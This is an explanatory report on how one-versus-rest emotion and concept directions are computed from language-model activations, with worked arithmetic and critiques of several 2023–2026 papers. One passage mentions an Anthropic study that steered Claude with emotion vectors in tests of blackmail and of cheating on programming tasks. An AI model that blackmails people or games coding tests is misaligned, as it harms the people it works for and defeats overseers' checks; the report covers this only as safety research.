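# One-versus-rest concept directions: contrasting one emotion, topic or persona with the other members of its category

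## What a one-versus-rest concept direction is

A one-versus-rest concept direction is a pattern in a language model's internal activity that represents one concept, such as fear, in contrast with others of the same kind, such as anger, sadness and joy. To find the direction for fear, researchers average the model's internal activity over texts about fear and subtract the average over texts about the other emotions. They can then use the direction to score a new text for fear or to push the model towards fearful wording as it writes. The same method can also be applied to story genres and writing styles, but most of the work from 2025 and 2026 concerns emotions.

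### From stories to a direction

A researcher who wants a direction for fear might start with a few hundred short stories, some about fear and the rest about anger, sadness or joy. A language model processes a story as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), passing them through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds a long list of numbers for each token, called the activation. A layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Do LLMs "Feel"?*). Each part adds its output to the list and passes the sum on. Engineers call this running total the residual stream, and most emotion studies take their activations from it.

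Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, studied Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model with 46 layers. Each layer produces a list of 4,608 numbers for every token, so a 300-token story yields 13,800 lists. To reduce these to one list per story, the researcher picks a single layer, often about two-thirds of the way up, and averages over the story's tokens. She then averages over all the fear stories to get the class mean for fear.

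Averaging over the fear stories mostly removes details that appear in only a few of them, such as a thunderstorm or a character's name, and keeps what the stories have in common. But they share much more than fear, since they are all in English, all narrative, and perhaps all by the same author. The class means for anger, sadness and joy also contain these shared properties, so subtracting those means helps isolate fear.

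Invented numbers make the step easier to follow. Suppose an activation had only three entries, the first high on any narrative prose, the second rising with unpleasantness and the third with threat. (A real activation has thousands, and no single entry need line up with anything nameable.)

| Average over | Narrative prose | Unpleasantness | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear stories | 10 | 3 | 4 |
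| Anger stories | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Sadness stories | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Joy stories | 10 | −3 | −1 |
| Sibling mean (anger, sadness and joy) | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Fear minus the sibling mean | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The bottom row is the direction. Subtracting the siblings' average removes the 10 that every story shares. Threat keeps its full value because the siblings on average have none, and unpleasantness keeps part of its value because one of the three siblings is joy. Geometrically, the row is an arrow from the siblings' average to fear. Some papers include fear itself in the average they subtract, which shortens the arrow but doesn't change its direction.

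Calling such an arrow "fear" assumes the linear representation hypothesis. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, state this as the idea that many concepts people would recognise correspond to directions in the residual stream, so that more of the concept means further along the arrow. Hollowell adopts the assumption but notes that one arrow may capture a blend of emotions poorly and does not record which character in a story is frightened. The name also leaves open whether the model has feelings. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, use "emotion vector" strictly for a direction associated with texts that carry an emotion label, and this report uses the term in the same sense.

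### Reading and steering

*Representation engineering* is a name for studying models through directions of this kind. *Representation Engineering* (2023), the paper that set out the programme, divides it into reading and control.

Reading means using the direction as a probe. The researcher runs a new text through the model, takes its activation at the same layer, multiplies it entry by entry with the direction and adds up the products. The sum, called a projection, is the text's score. In the invented example, fear stories score 22 on average, anger stories 10, sadness stories 6 and joy stories −10. Anger scores well above joy because the direction still contains some unpleasantness, even though an angry story need not contain any fear. With a direction for each member of the category, the researcher can compute a profile of scores for each text. Khan and colleagues compute eight per text,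 from joy to disgust.

Researchers can also use the direction to control the model, which is called steering. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to its activations, and the remaining layers use the changed values. For example, adding half the fear direction to an activation of (10, 0, 0) gives (10, 1, 2). If the direction represents fear, the output should become more fearful. *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models* (Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the question "How is the weather?", where adding a vector for positive style should shift the answer towards something like "The weather is great!" The multiplier sets the strength of the steering, and the researcher can make it negative to steer away from the concept.

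The two uses support different claims. A probe score that rises on fearful texts shows a correlation: information about fear can be recovered, but the model may not use it. Steering tests whether a change along the direction causes a change in the model's behavior. *Representation Engineering* adds two stricter tests, which are removing the direction to see whether performance drops and restoring it to see whether performance recovers. The paper also notes that a direction good for reading may not be good for control, so passing one kind of test doesn't establish that a vector would pass the other.

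### Other things to subtract

A researcher could use the class mean for fear without subtracting anything, but every score would then include a shared component, because activations are offset from zero in a consistent direction whatever the text. In the invented example, the raw fear mean (10, 3, 4) gives scores from 87 for joy to 125 for fear, and narrative prose contributes 100 to each score.

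The oldest way to get a direction for a concept is to contrast it with its opposite. Konen and colleagues describe earlier work that subtracted the activations on "hate" from those on "love". Positive and negative are also natural opposites, and *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) builds a vector for pleasantness from the mean over positive passages and the mean over negative ones. Fear has no clear opposite, since calm, courage and anger are all candidates, and most members of most categories have the same problem. Another option is to contrast the concept with neutral text, which *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes as the baseline for its emotion vectors.

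The baseline can also be a broad corpus, an approach that Jorgensen and colleagues call mean-centring. They treat each activation as the sum of some amount of the behaviour the researcher wants, a constant offset shared by all activations in the model, and noise particular to the text. Averaging over many target texts shrinks the noise but leaves the offset. To estimate the offset, they average the activations over 200 ordinary web documents from a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, then subtract that average from the target's. The method is attractive because it needs only examples of the target and ordinary text, not an opposite concept or other members of the category.

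But the derivation treats everything in the target texts apart from the wanted behaviour as noise that averages to zero, which holds only for properties that vary from one text to the next. Jorgensen and colleagues made their fantasy set by asking a GPT-3.5 model 200 times for a fantasy story of at most ten lines, so every text is a short story by the same chatbot. Those shared properties do not average out, and web documents mostly lack them, so the subtraction leaves them in. If the web average in the invented example were (8, 0, 0), the fear vector would be (2, 3, 4), which still contains some narrative prose and all of the unpleasantness. Subtracting the average of sibling stories from the same source instead would remove the narrative part.

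The rest of this report addresses two questions, the first of which is what the comparison set contributes to the direction. In the four-emotion example, subtracting the siblings cancelled what they share with fear and left the rest. Had the researcher subtracted joy alone, her direction would have been (0, 6, 5), which is more about unpleasantness than threat. Had she subtracted anger alone, it would have been (0, 0, 3). These two directions and her original one could equally well be called a "fear direction", but they would rank new texts differently. The direction can also pick up confounds, which are other properties that happen to differ between the fear stories and the comparison stories. If the fear stories were longer or mostly took place at night, the direction would partly represent length or darkness.

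The subtraction contrasts fear only with anger, sadness and joy, and only in stories, so the resulting direction may not separate fear from disgust, which was not in the set, or work on other kinds of text. For example, a safety manual for a chemical plant could describe plenty of threat but nobody who is afraid. If its activation were (0, 1, 4), it would score 18, close to the 22 of a fear story. Testing whether real models behave like this requires texts, emotions and tasks that were not used to make the vector.

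### How the method developed

Using related concepts as the comparison predates the emotion studies of 2025 and 2026 by several years. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) studied how much a concept matters to an image classifier, such as stripes when the network recognises a zebra. They collected photos of striped things and a set of random photos, then trained a linear classifier on the network's activations to tell the two sets apart. They called the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary a concept activation vector, and measured how the network's zebra output changed after a small step along it.

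Vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, tended to overlap. Kim and colleagues considered this natural and, for finer distinctions, proposed a relative version that replaces the random photos in the negative set with examples of related concepts. For stripes, the negative set combines dotted and meshed textures. This already contrasts one concept with the rest of its category, but it gets the direction from a trained classifier, whereas the later work on language models uses the difference of two averages.

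By 2023, interest had moved to language models. *Representation Engineering* included emotion among its concepts and mentioned the difference between group averages as one way to find a direction, though its experiments relied mainly on principal component analysis, which finds the lines along which data vary most. Jorgensen and colleagues introduced mean-centring the same year to address the limits of existing methods, some of which needed an opposite, some a short description of the behaviour, and others computationally intensive training. Their example of a category without opposites was story genre, with fantasy, science fiction and sports as its members.

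Konen and colleagues compute a style's vector by subtracting the average over all the other styles in its category, partly to reduce the number of vectors needed. Earlier steering work shifted a text from a known source style to a target style, which takes *n* × (*n* − 1) vectors for *n* styles, or thirty for six emotions. Their method needs only one vector per style, or six for the same emotions, and works without knowing the text's original style. They tried it on Reddit comments labelled with sadness, joy, fear, anger, surprise or disgust, and on two categories with only two members each, positive against negative reviews and Shakespearean against modern English. When a category has two members, the rest is just the opposite style, so the older method is a special case of the newer one.

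Wang and colleagues used the same six emotions in 2025. They had a model respond to one everyday scenario in six emotional tones, then subtracted the average over the six responses to remove the scenario's effect. They called that average a neutral baseline, but the name is debatable because the average mixes anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust.

One-versus-rest directions came into wide use in 2026, after Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) appeared on 2 April. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed 171 emotion words, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who experience each one, and recorded the model's activations as it read the stories back. It then steered the model with the resulting "emotion vectors" in tests of blackmail and of cheating on programming tasks, which made the vectors relevant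 to safety in a way that earlier work on style was not. According to Hollowell, who rebuilt the procedure for Gemma from the accompanying paper, each emotion's vector is its average activation minus the average over all 171 emotions. Neutral text is used only afterwards, to clean up the vectors. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, however, summarises Anthropic's method as subtracting a neutral baseline, so it helps to check what a given paper subtracted.

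Others soon applied the construction to new material. Khan and colleagues contrast each of eight emotions with the other seven, using Reddit comments instead of generated stories. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, compute vectors for six emotions from stories, synthetic images and photographs of faces. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) builds 23 emotion vectors as part of a study of simulated legal testimony, subtracting the average over all 23 from each.

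Two papers that build on the Anthropic study can both report a "fear vector" and calculate it in different ways. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) presents its vectors as following that study, but its formula takes each emotion's raw average and removes the patterns found in neutral stories, without using an average across emotions. Hollowell examined eight recent papers in this line of work and found that only one follows the original extraction protocol and none reproduces the full pipeline.

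## How the vectors are computed

Anthropic's method starts with a list of 171 emotion words. The list includes many near-synonyms (afraid, frightened, scared and terrified) and a few words for conditions that many people wouldn't call emotions (sleepy, stuck and vigilant, for example).

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories, each about a paragraph long, for every pairing of an emotion word from the list with one of 100 topics. That makes 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in all. The topics are mostly small domestic or professional events, such as a neighbour wanting to install a fence, a chef receiving a harsh review, or two coworkers spending three hours stuck in an elevator.

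The researchers instructed the model never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym, and to convey the feeling through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting. Without this ban, nearly every fear story would contain "afraid" or "scared", and the average would partly represent those words. The researchers checked the stories by reading ten random ones for each of thirty emotions, about 0.15% of the total. For the other 141 emotions, they relied on the model's interpretation of the word.

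The researchers run the stories back through the model and average its activations over each story's tokens, starting at the 50th token because the emotion should be apparent by then. Because they average within each story first, a long story counts no more than a short one. They then subtract the category mean from an emotion's class mean to get the raw vector. Most of the published results use a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

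The last step is neutral-component removal. Anthropic noticed that scores along the raw vectors sometimes moved for reasons unrelated to emotion. So it generated a set of ordinary exchanges between a person and an AI assistant, including programming tasks and factual questions, and recorded the activations on those too. Principal component analysis ranks the directions along which these neutral activations vary, starting with the direction of greatest variation. The researchers kept the top directions, as many as it took to explain 50% of the variance, and deleted from each emotion vector whatever lay along them. If the kept directions are *u*₁ to *u*ⱼ, each of length one and at right angles to the others, the cleaned version of a vector *v* is

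*v* − (*v* · *u*₁)*u*₁ − … − (*v* · *u*ⱼ)*u*ⱼ

where the dot stands for the same calculation that gives a probe score. Suppose that neutral text in the invented four-emotion example varied mainly in the second entry, unpleasantness. The fear vector (0, 2, 4) would then become (0, 0, 4). Nobody subtracts the neutral text's average, so this is a different operation from using a neutral baseline. It is also a minor one in this study, since the qualitative findings hold for the raw vectors as well.

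To check the finished vectors, the researchers looked at their scores across the original stories. The scores were highest where a character's emotion shows or can be inferred. A vector for a general property of the text, such as its style, would have had similar scores throughout each story.

### Why every emotion gets the same topics

Every emotion has stories on the same 100 topics, with the same number of stories for each emotion-topic pair. Statisticians call this a crossed design. It matters because topics also affect the activations. The activation on a story is approximately the sum of four parts: one shared by all the stories, one due to the emotion, one due to the topic, and a remainder specific to that story.

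If a researcher asked for fear stories and joy stories without fixing the topics, many of the fear stories would probably be about break-ins and many of the joy stories about weddings. Suppose all of them were, and that a break-in adds 2 to the threat entry whatever the character feels, while a wedding adds nothing. The fear mean would then contain 2 units of threat that come from the topic, and subtracting the joy mean would not remove them. With crossed topics, half of the stories for each emotion are about break-ins, so both means contain 1 unit from this source and the subtraction removes it completely.

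The cancellation removes any effect that a topic has on all emotions alike, including effects nobody thought of, but it doesn't remove effects that depend on the emotion. Several of Anthropic's topics are bad news, such as an eviction notice, a denied scholarship or a manuscript rejected by a dream publisher. A sad story about an eviction is easy to write, but a blissful one needs a turn in the plot to explain the bliss. If many of the blissful stories contain such a turn, the blissful vector could partly represent it.

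Crossing also requires a person or model to write texts to order. Studies that use existing text have to accept its topics. On Reddit, people who write grateful comments have usually just received help, unlike most people who write angry ones, so a vector computed from such comments may partly reflect their topic as well as the emotion.

### Other recipes

Konen and colleagues worked with about 5,000 comments from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that human annotators labelled with 27 emotions. They kept comments that map clearly onto six basic emotions and recorded the activations of Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. They computed vectors for several layers and used layers 18 to 20 for steering.

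They also tried a slower way to compute a vector for each sentence. They started with a random vector and adjusted it for up to 400 rounds, until adding it to the model made the model produce that sentence from an empty prompt. They then averaged and subtracted these vectors as they had the activations. This method took around 100 hours for GoEmotions and succeeded for only 89 comments, whereas recording activations took at most 8 hours per dataset and worked for every text.

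Khan and colleagues used the same collection with eight emotions: joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust. They kept the 7,417 comments from the training portion that carry exactly one of these labels and averaged over each comment's tokens.

They also chose the layer more systematically than most papers do. For each layer, they measured how well the vectors separate the emotions in held-out comments and in EmpatheticDialogues, a dataset of conversations. They used AUROC, the chance that a random text with the emotion scores higher than a random text without it. They smoothed the results over three neighbouring layers and considered both the average across emotions and the weaker emotions, each time using the result from the worse of the two datasets. On this basis, they chose layer 14 in the smaller of their two Qwen models and layer 18 in the larger.

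The same study applied neutral-component removal, using 12,810 neutral comments and Anthropic's threshold of 50%. At the chosen layers, a single direction accounted for more than 99% of the variance in neutral text, so the procedure deleted only that direction. Any threshold between 30% and 70% would have given the same result. In a model whose neutral activations vary more evenly across directions, a 50% threshold could remove dozens of them. Comparing two studies therefore requires knowing how many directions each one deleted, as well as its threshold.

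Wang and colleagues used the most tightly controlled texts. They had GPT-4o-mini write 160 neutral everyday scenarios, such as handing a weekly report to a manager, and gave each one a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, for a total of 480 events. They then instructed a small Llama model to reply to every event in each of six emotions, including those that didn't fit the event. For example, it had to reply angrily to the news that a brainstorming session had led to a successful product launch plan.

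The activation comes from the last token of the input, just before the reply. The six versions of an event differ only in the emotion that the instruction names, which makes the comparison very clean. But because the instruction names the emotion, which Anthropic's method bans, the resulting direction could represent an instruction to sound angry as much as anger itself.

| Study | Texts | Activation | What the authors subtract | Afterwards |
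|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 171 emotions, 1,200 generated stories each, same 100 topics | Average over tokens from the 50th | Mean across the emotions | Neutral-component removal |
| Konen and colleagues | Six emotions, about 5,000 Reddit comments | One list per comment and layer | Average over all comments with other labels | Multiplied by a steering strength |
| Wang and colleagues | Six emotions, 480 events each | Last token of the input | Mean of the six versions of the same event, then the global mean | Scaled to length one |
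| Khan and colleagues | Eight emotions, 7,417 Reddit comments | Average over all the comment's tokens | Unweighted mean of the other seven class means | Kept both raw and with neutral components removed |

### Sibling mean or category mean

The table shows four different subtractions, but several of them turn out to be the same operation. Take a category with *K* members. Call the target's class mean *m*, the category mean *M* and the sibling mean *S*. The *K* class means add up to *K* × *M*, so the siblings' class means add up to *K* × *M* − *m*. There are *K* − 1 siblings, which gives

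*S* = (*K* × *M* − *m*) / (*K* − 1)

Subtracting this from *m* and collecting terms gives

*m* − *S* = *K* / (*K* − 1) × (*m* − *M*)

Subtracting the sibling mean gives the same vector as subtracting the category mean and multiplying the result by a fixed number. In the four-emotion example, the category mean is (10, 1.5, 1), and fear minus the category mean is (0, 1.5, 3). Multiplying by 4/3 gives (0, 2, 4), which equals fear minus the sibling mean.

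The factor is 2 for a category of two, 1.2 for six members and about 1.006 for 171. It is the same for every member, so it never changes which emotion scores highest on a text. Scaling the vectors to a standard length, as Wang and colleagues do, removes it. The factor matters only when researchers use a vector at its original length, as Konen and colleagues do when they multiply it by a steering strength. In their category of positive and negative reviews, a strength of 1 adds a vector twice as long as it would be if they had subtracted the mean of both classes.

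By a similar argument, if every event has all six versions, subtracting each event's average and then averaging over events gives the same vectors as ignoring the events and subtracting the category mean once at the end. For anger, the result is the average anger activation minus the average of the event averages, which is the category mean. Wang and colleagues' second subtraction then removes nothing, because the six vectors already average to zero.

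The order of subtracting and averaging matters only if some replies are missing, and a few are, because only those that expressed the intended emotion were kept. The success rates imply that about 33 of 2,880 replies were dropped, including 13 for surprise and 10 for happiness. If the failures for surprise were mostly in medical scenarios, for example, the surprise mean would contain slightly less medical content than the others. Subtracting within each event first removes most of that imbalance, because the event's contribution is gone before the averaging over events. With about 1% of the replies missing, the order probably makes little difference.

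### Unequal classes

The equivalence between the sibling mean and the category mean assumes that the class means are weighted equally. Khan and colleagues explicitly weight them this way, whereas Konen and colleagues pool all samples from the other styles and average over the pool. The two methods agree when the classes are equally large, as in a crossed design; otherwise, the largest classes dominate the pooled average.

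Suppose the collection in the invented example holds 100 stories each for fear, anger and sadness but 800 for joy. Joy then makes up 80% of the pool that the researcher subtracts from fear. The pooled average is (10, −1.8, −0.7) instead of (10, 1, 0), which changes the fear vector from (0, 2, 4) to (0, 4.8, 4.7). Threat counted twice as much as unpleasantness in the original vector, but now the two count about the same. The vector has moved most of the way towards the contrast of fear with joy alone, (0, 6, 5).

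With pooling, the vector still points in the same direction whether the average includes the target or leaves it out. If the target has *n* of the *N* examples, the difference between its mean and the pooled average of the rest equals *N* / (*N* − *n*) times the difference between its mean and the pooled average of all the examples. With pooling, this factor differs between emotions and is largest for the one with the most examples, so raw scores for a common emotion and a rare one are on slightly different scales.

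Collections of natural text are rarely balanced. Konen and colleagues managed to train a vector for each of 89 GoEmotions comments, but especially few of those comments expressed disgust or surprise. An average over the whole set would mostly reflect the other four emotions.

Equal weighting can also make the average noisier, because the class mean of a rare emotion rests on few examples but counts as much as one based on thousands. The choice also depends on the question. Someone who wants to find fearful comments on Reddit might reasonably prefer a pooled average, which represents the typical comment in the collection that isn't about fear. An unweighted average represents the typical other emotion on the list. It is easier to defend for statements about how a model represents fear as opposed to other emotions, because it doesn't change when somebody adds more joyful comments.

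### What the subtraction forces on the vectors

Subtracting the category mean has consequences that have nothing to do with the model or with emotions. Add up all *K* vectors before any rescaling. The class means sum to *K* × *M*, the subtraction takes away *M* a total of *K* times, and the result is zero. In the four-emotion example, measured from the category mean, the vectors are:

| Emotion | Narrative prose | Unpleasantness | Threat |
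|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Anger | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Sadness | 0 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Joy | 0 | −4.5 | −2 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Because the vectors sum to zero, each one is the negative of the sum of the others. If the category contains only joy, fear, anger and sadness, you can compute the joy vector from the other three alone. Removing neutral components doesn't change this, since it deletes the same directions from every vector and the sum stays at zero.

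Because the *K* raw vectors add up to zero, any text's scores along them also add up to zero. An average fear story gets 16.5 for fear, 4.5 for anger, 0.5 for sadness and −21.5 for joy. No text can score above zero on every emotion, so a passage equally full of fear, anger, sadness and joy could get the same flat profile as a passage with no emotion in it. If one score rises, at least one other has to fall, so a drop in joy alongside a rise in fear may not be separate evidence about the text.

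The *K* vectors therefore span at most *K* − 1 dimensions. To account for this, Khan and colleagues compare the damage from deleting the space spanned by their eight emotion vectors with the damage from deleting a random seven-dimensional space. The limit also holds when classes of unequal size are pooled or the vectors are scaled to length one, because the vectors still sum to zero when given suitable positive weights.

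The zero sum also limits how similar the vectors can be to one another. Researchers usually measure this with the cosine, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The squared length of the sum of all the vectors is zero. Multiplied out, it consists of each vector's squared length plus the product of every vector with every other. If all *K* vectors have the same length *L*, this reads

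0 = *K* × *L*² + *K*(*K* − 1) × *L*² × (average cosine)

which makes the average cosine between two different members −1/(*K* − 1).

| Members in the category | Sibling contrast ÷ category contrast | Most dimensions the vectors can span | Average cosine at equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 3 | −0.33 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 5 | −0.2 |
| 8 | 1.14 | 7 | −0.14 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 19 | −0.05 |
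| 171 | 1.006 | 170 | −0.006 |

The method therefore creates some opposition between members of the same category. With two members, the vectors always point in exactly opposite directions, even if the two groups come from randomly splitting a set of recipes. With six emotions, the average cosine between vectors is −0.2, so a cosine of −0.2 between fear and surprise is not evidence that the model treats them as opposed, and only a departure from that average is informative.

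For 171 emotions the forced average is close to zero, so an individual negative value means more. Anthropic reports high cosines between related emotions, such as fear and anxiety, and negative ones between opposites, such as joy and sadness. These two findings are still not independent, because an average near zero requires positive cosines within groups to be offset by negative ones between groups. If half the emotions are pleasant and half unpleasant, and the average cosine within each half is 0.3, the average cosine between the halves has to be about −0.3.

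Real vectors have different lengths, so their average cosine can differ from the equal-length value. The four in the example range in length from 1.5 for anger to 4.9 for joy, and their average cosine is −0.18 instead of the −0.33 that equal lengths would give. The average can even be positive if one very long vector balances many short ones that point the other way.

The average cosine between pairs of vectors still can't exceed 1 − 4/*K*. Because the original vectors sum to zero, some weighted average of the vectors scaled to length one is also zero, with positive weights that add up to one. No weight can exceed one half, since the other vectors have to cancel the one with the largest weight. Subtracting twice this weighted average from the plain sum of the unit vectors leaves the sum unchanged, but makes the coefficient of each vector one minus twice its weight. These coefficients are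 never negative and add up to *K* − 2, so the sum can't be longer than *K* − 2, which gives the limit on the average cosine. For 20 emotions the limit is 0.8, and reaching it would take 19 vectors pointing in one direction and one pointing in the opposite direction, with a length equal to the combined length of the other 19.

### The high cosines in small models

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* took 20 of the emotions Anthropic used, chosen to include pleasant and unpleasant, energetic and calm ones, and computed their vectors in several open models. In SmolLM2-1.7B, which has 24 layers, the average cosine between two emotion vectors was 0.960 at layer 6, 0.357 at layer 12, 0.407 at layer 18 and 0.930 at layer 24. Other models had averages between about 0.44 and 0.67 at their middle layers. No model had a negative cosine between opposites such as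 happy and sad.

The paper attributes its method to Anthropic and concludes that, in small models, subtracting means does not produce an emotion space organised by pleasantness. It suggests lack of capacity as one possible reason and compares the models to children, who experience particular emotions before they develop an abstract idea of positive and negative feeling.

The average pairwise cosine of 20 vectors centred on their own category mean cannot exceed 0.8, whatever the model's size, so values of 0.960 and 0.930 are impossible. If the vectors had equal lengths, the average would be −0.05. The middle-layer averages are possible, but only if a few emotions have vectors far longer than the rest.

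The paper's neutral baseline explains the discrepancy. In the main method, the model writes ten stories per emotion. The author takes the activation at the midpoint of each story and subtracts the mean activation for neutral text. All 20 vectors therefore contain whatever the emotional stories share and neutral text lacks. If that shared component is large, the vectors all point roughly the same way.

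The reported average cosines give a rough estimate of how much the 20 emotion vectors have in common. When the vectors are scaled to length one, as the author did, the shared fraction of their squared length is the squared length of their mean, which equals (1 + 19 × average cosine) / 20. This fraction is 0.96 at layer 6 of SmolLM2, so only about 4% of the squared length distinguishes one emotion from another. At layer 12 it is 0.39, which leaves 61%.

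By the same reasoning, if the common part makes up the same share *s* of every vector, removing it would change the cosine between two opposites from *c* to (*c* − *s*) / (1 − *s*). The reported cosine of 0.322 between happy and sad in SmolLM2 would fall to about −0.1. The cosine between loving and hostile in Mistral 7B, reported as 0.182, would fall to about −0.5 if it comes from the story method, where the model's average was 0.439. These are estimates from rounded averages, and the value for happy and sad is hardly different from the −0.05 that the subtraction alone would produce. Even so, they show that positive cosines between opposites, measured from a neutral baseline, can't establish that a small model fails to distinguish pleasant from unpleasant emotions.

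High cosines can arise because activations in many language models cluster in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy, which makes any two texts look alike. To allow for this, the paper measures the average cosine among 20 neutral factual sentences, which is 0.808 for SmolLM2 and 0.988 for Gemma-3 1B. It treats the gap between 0.808 and the emotion vectors' 0.357 as evidence of structure specific to emotions. But subtracting a neutral mean strips the emotion vectors of most of the offset that all activations share, which would lower their cosines on its own. If the neutral sentences keep that offset, the comparison is hard to interpret.

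A comparison between two methods in the same paper has a related weakness. In the alternative method, the model reads three prewritten passages per emotion, and the author takes the activation at the last token. These vectors had higher average cosines in all seven available comparisons, ranging from about 0.60 to 0.67. The author concludes that stories the model writes itself separate the emotions better. However, the author doesn't mention subtraction when describing the reading method, although the materials include three neutral passages. If the vectors are raw averages, they contain the full offset, and part of the advantage of writing over reading would come from the baseline.

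The average cosine is a poor basis for choosing a layer or a method. If the vectors were measured from the category mean, it would be close to −0.05 at every layer where they have roughly equal lengths, including layers that contain no usable information about emotion. A test on new texts, like the one Khan and colleagues used to choose their layers, avoids this problem.

The vectors could be corrected without running the models again. Before scaling, each vector is an emotion's class mean minus the same neutral mean. Subtracting the average of all 20 unscaled vectors from each one cancels the neutral mean and leaves exactly the emotion's contrast with the category mean.

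## What the subtraction removes, and whether the average sibling is neutral

Subtracting the average of the 20 small-model vectors removes not only the neutral mean but also whatever the 20 emotions have in common and neutral text lacks, which may be exactly what somebody looking for emotional text wants to keep. To see what goes and what stays, split the class mean of member *k* into three parts:

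*m*ₖ = *b* + *s* + *d*ₖ

Here *b* is the background, the average activation on neutral texts that otherwise resemble the emotional ones (with the same author, length and topics, say). The shared component *s* is what all members of the category add to the background, and *d*ₖ is what member *k* adds on top of that. If *d̄* stands for the average of the specific parts, the category mean is *b* + *s* + *d̄*, and the contrast works out as

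*m*ₖ − *M* = (*b* + *s* + *d*ₖ) − (*b* + *s* + *d̄*) = *d*ₖ − *d̄*

The subtraction cancels both the background *b* and the shared component *s*. Subtracting a neutral baseline instead removes only *b* and leaves *s* + *d*ₖ. The two kinds of vector therefore differ by *s* + *d̄*, which is the same for every emotion on the list.

The split between *s* and *d*ₖ is partly a convention, since moving some unpleasantness from *s* into every *d*ₖ leaves all the class means unchanged. The simplest choice is to make the *d*ₖ average to zero. Then *s* is the difference between the category mean and the background, and the one-versus-rest contrast is *d*ₖ.

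So a "fear" vector made this way need not represent that a text is emotional at all. If every story in the invented four-emotion example had a 5 in a fourth entry for "somebody here feels something", the subtraction would remove that 5 from the fear vector, just as it removes the shared value for narrative prose.

On the vector for emotion *k*, the average neutral text scores lower than the average emotional text by *s* · *d*ₖ. These gaps add up to zero over the category because the specific parts do. So either every gap is zero and none of the vectors separates neutral from emotional text on average, or the average neutral text scores higher than the average emotional text on at least one vector. Calm is a likely candidate, so a monitor built from such vectors might label neutral text, such as a tax form, as calm.

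### Do models build specific concepts on general ones?

Any set of averages can be split this way. The split would tell us more if models represented "emotion" and "fear" separately, so that one could change without the other. Researchers have looked for this kind of structure mostly in categories of nouns.

Much of that work builds on *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al., 2025). Nava and Wyart (2026) summarise its reasoning in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. A vector that turns "bird" into "fish" should change which animal the model writes about, but not whether it writes about an animal. The vector for bird should therefore equal the vector for animal plus a refinement at right angles to it. For emotions, the one-versus-rest contrast would be the refinement.

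Park and colleagues tested this on a model's unembedding vectors. The model has one for each token in its vocabulary and uses them to turn its final activation into scores for the next token. The researchers took concepts from WordNet, a database that links words by "is a kind of", and estimated each concept's vector from the vectors of the words beneath it. The difference between a child concept's vector and its parent's was nearly perpendicular to the parent's. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* that this test covers only one part of the model and only concepts that fit into a single token.

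Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, studied layer activations in 44 image and language models. They rescaled each model's activations so that every direction had the same variance, then averaged three cosines over layers and WordNet pairs. A child and its parent had a cosine of 0.72. The child minus the parent had a cosine of about zero with the parent, as Park and colleagues would predict. Two siblings, with their parent subtracted from each, had a cosine of about −0.30, so they pointed somewhat away from each other. The pattern held at every layer. Shang and colleagues interpret it as a general rule for how models organise concepts, in which children keep their parent's features and point away from their siblings.

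### How much of the −0.30 is arithmetic

If the parent were the average of its children, two of the three numbers would come out much the same for any group of vectors. The differences between the children and the parent would add up to zero, and so would the dot products of those differences with the parent, which makes the differences perpendicular to the parent on average. The siblings would also have to oppose each other, for the same reason that one-versus-rest vectors do. By the same formula, for differences of equal length, −0.30 corresponds to 4.3 children.

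The table compares the reported figures with those for an artificial parent, the average of four unrelated concept vectors of equal length.

| Point of reference | Child with reference | Child minus reference, with reference | Two siblings, each minus reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent concept, reported | 0.72 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| Random unrelated concept, reported | 0.00 | −0.71 | 0.73 |
| Average of four unrelated concepts, calculated | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.33 |

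Whether this explains the result depends on how Shang and colleagues defined a parent. They represent each concept by the average over the members of its class in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and take the links between classes from WordNet. They don't specify whether the members of "mammal" include those of "dog" and "cat". Even if "mammal" has its own separate pictures, each one shows a particular kind of mammal, so their average should lie close to a weighted average of the children's averages. I suspect this arithmetic accounts for most of the −0.30, but the published figure is an average over parents with different numbers of children. Plotting the sibling cosine against the number of children would test this, since arithmetic alone would give −1 for two children and −0.11 for ten.

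The random reference in the second row doesn't rule out this explanation. If two vectors are orthogonal and equally long, their difference has a cosine of −0.71 with the one subtracted. The control shows that an arbitrary concept doesn't behave like a parent. An artificial parent, made by averaging a few randomly chosen concepts, would be a harder test, and it would look like a real one on two of the three measures.

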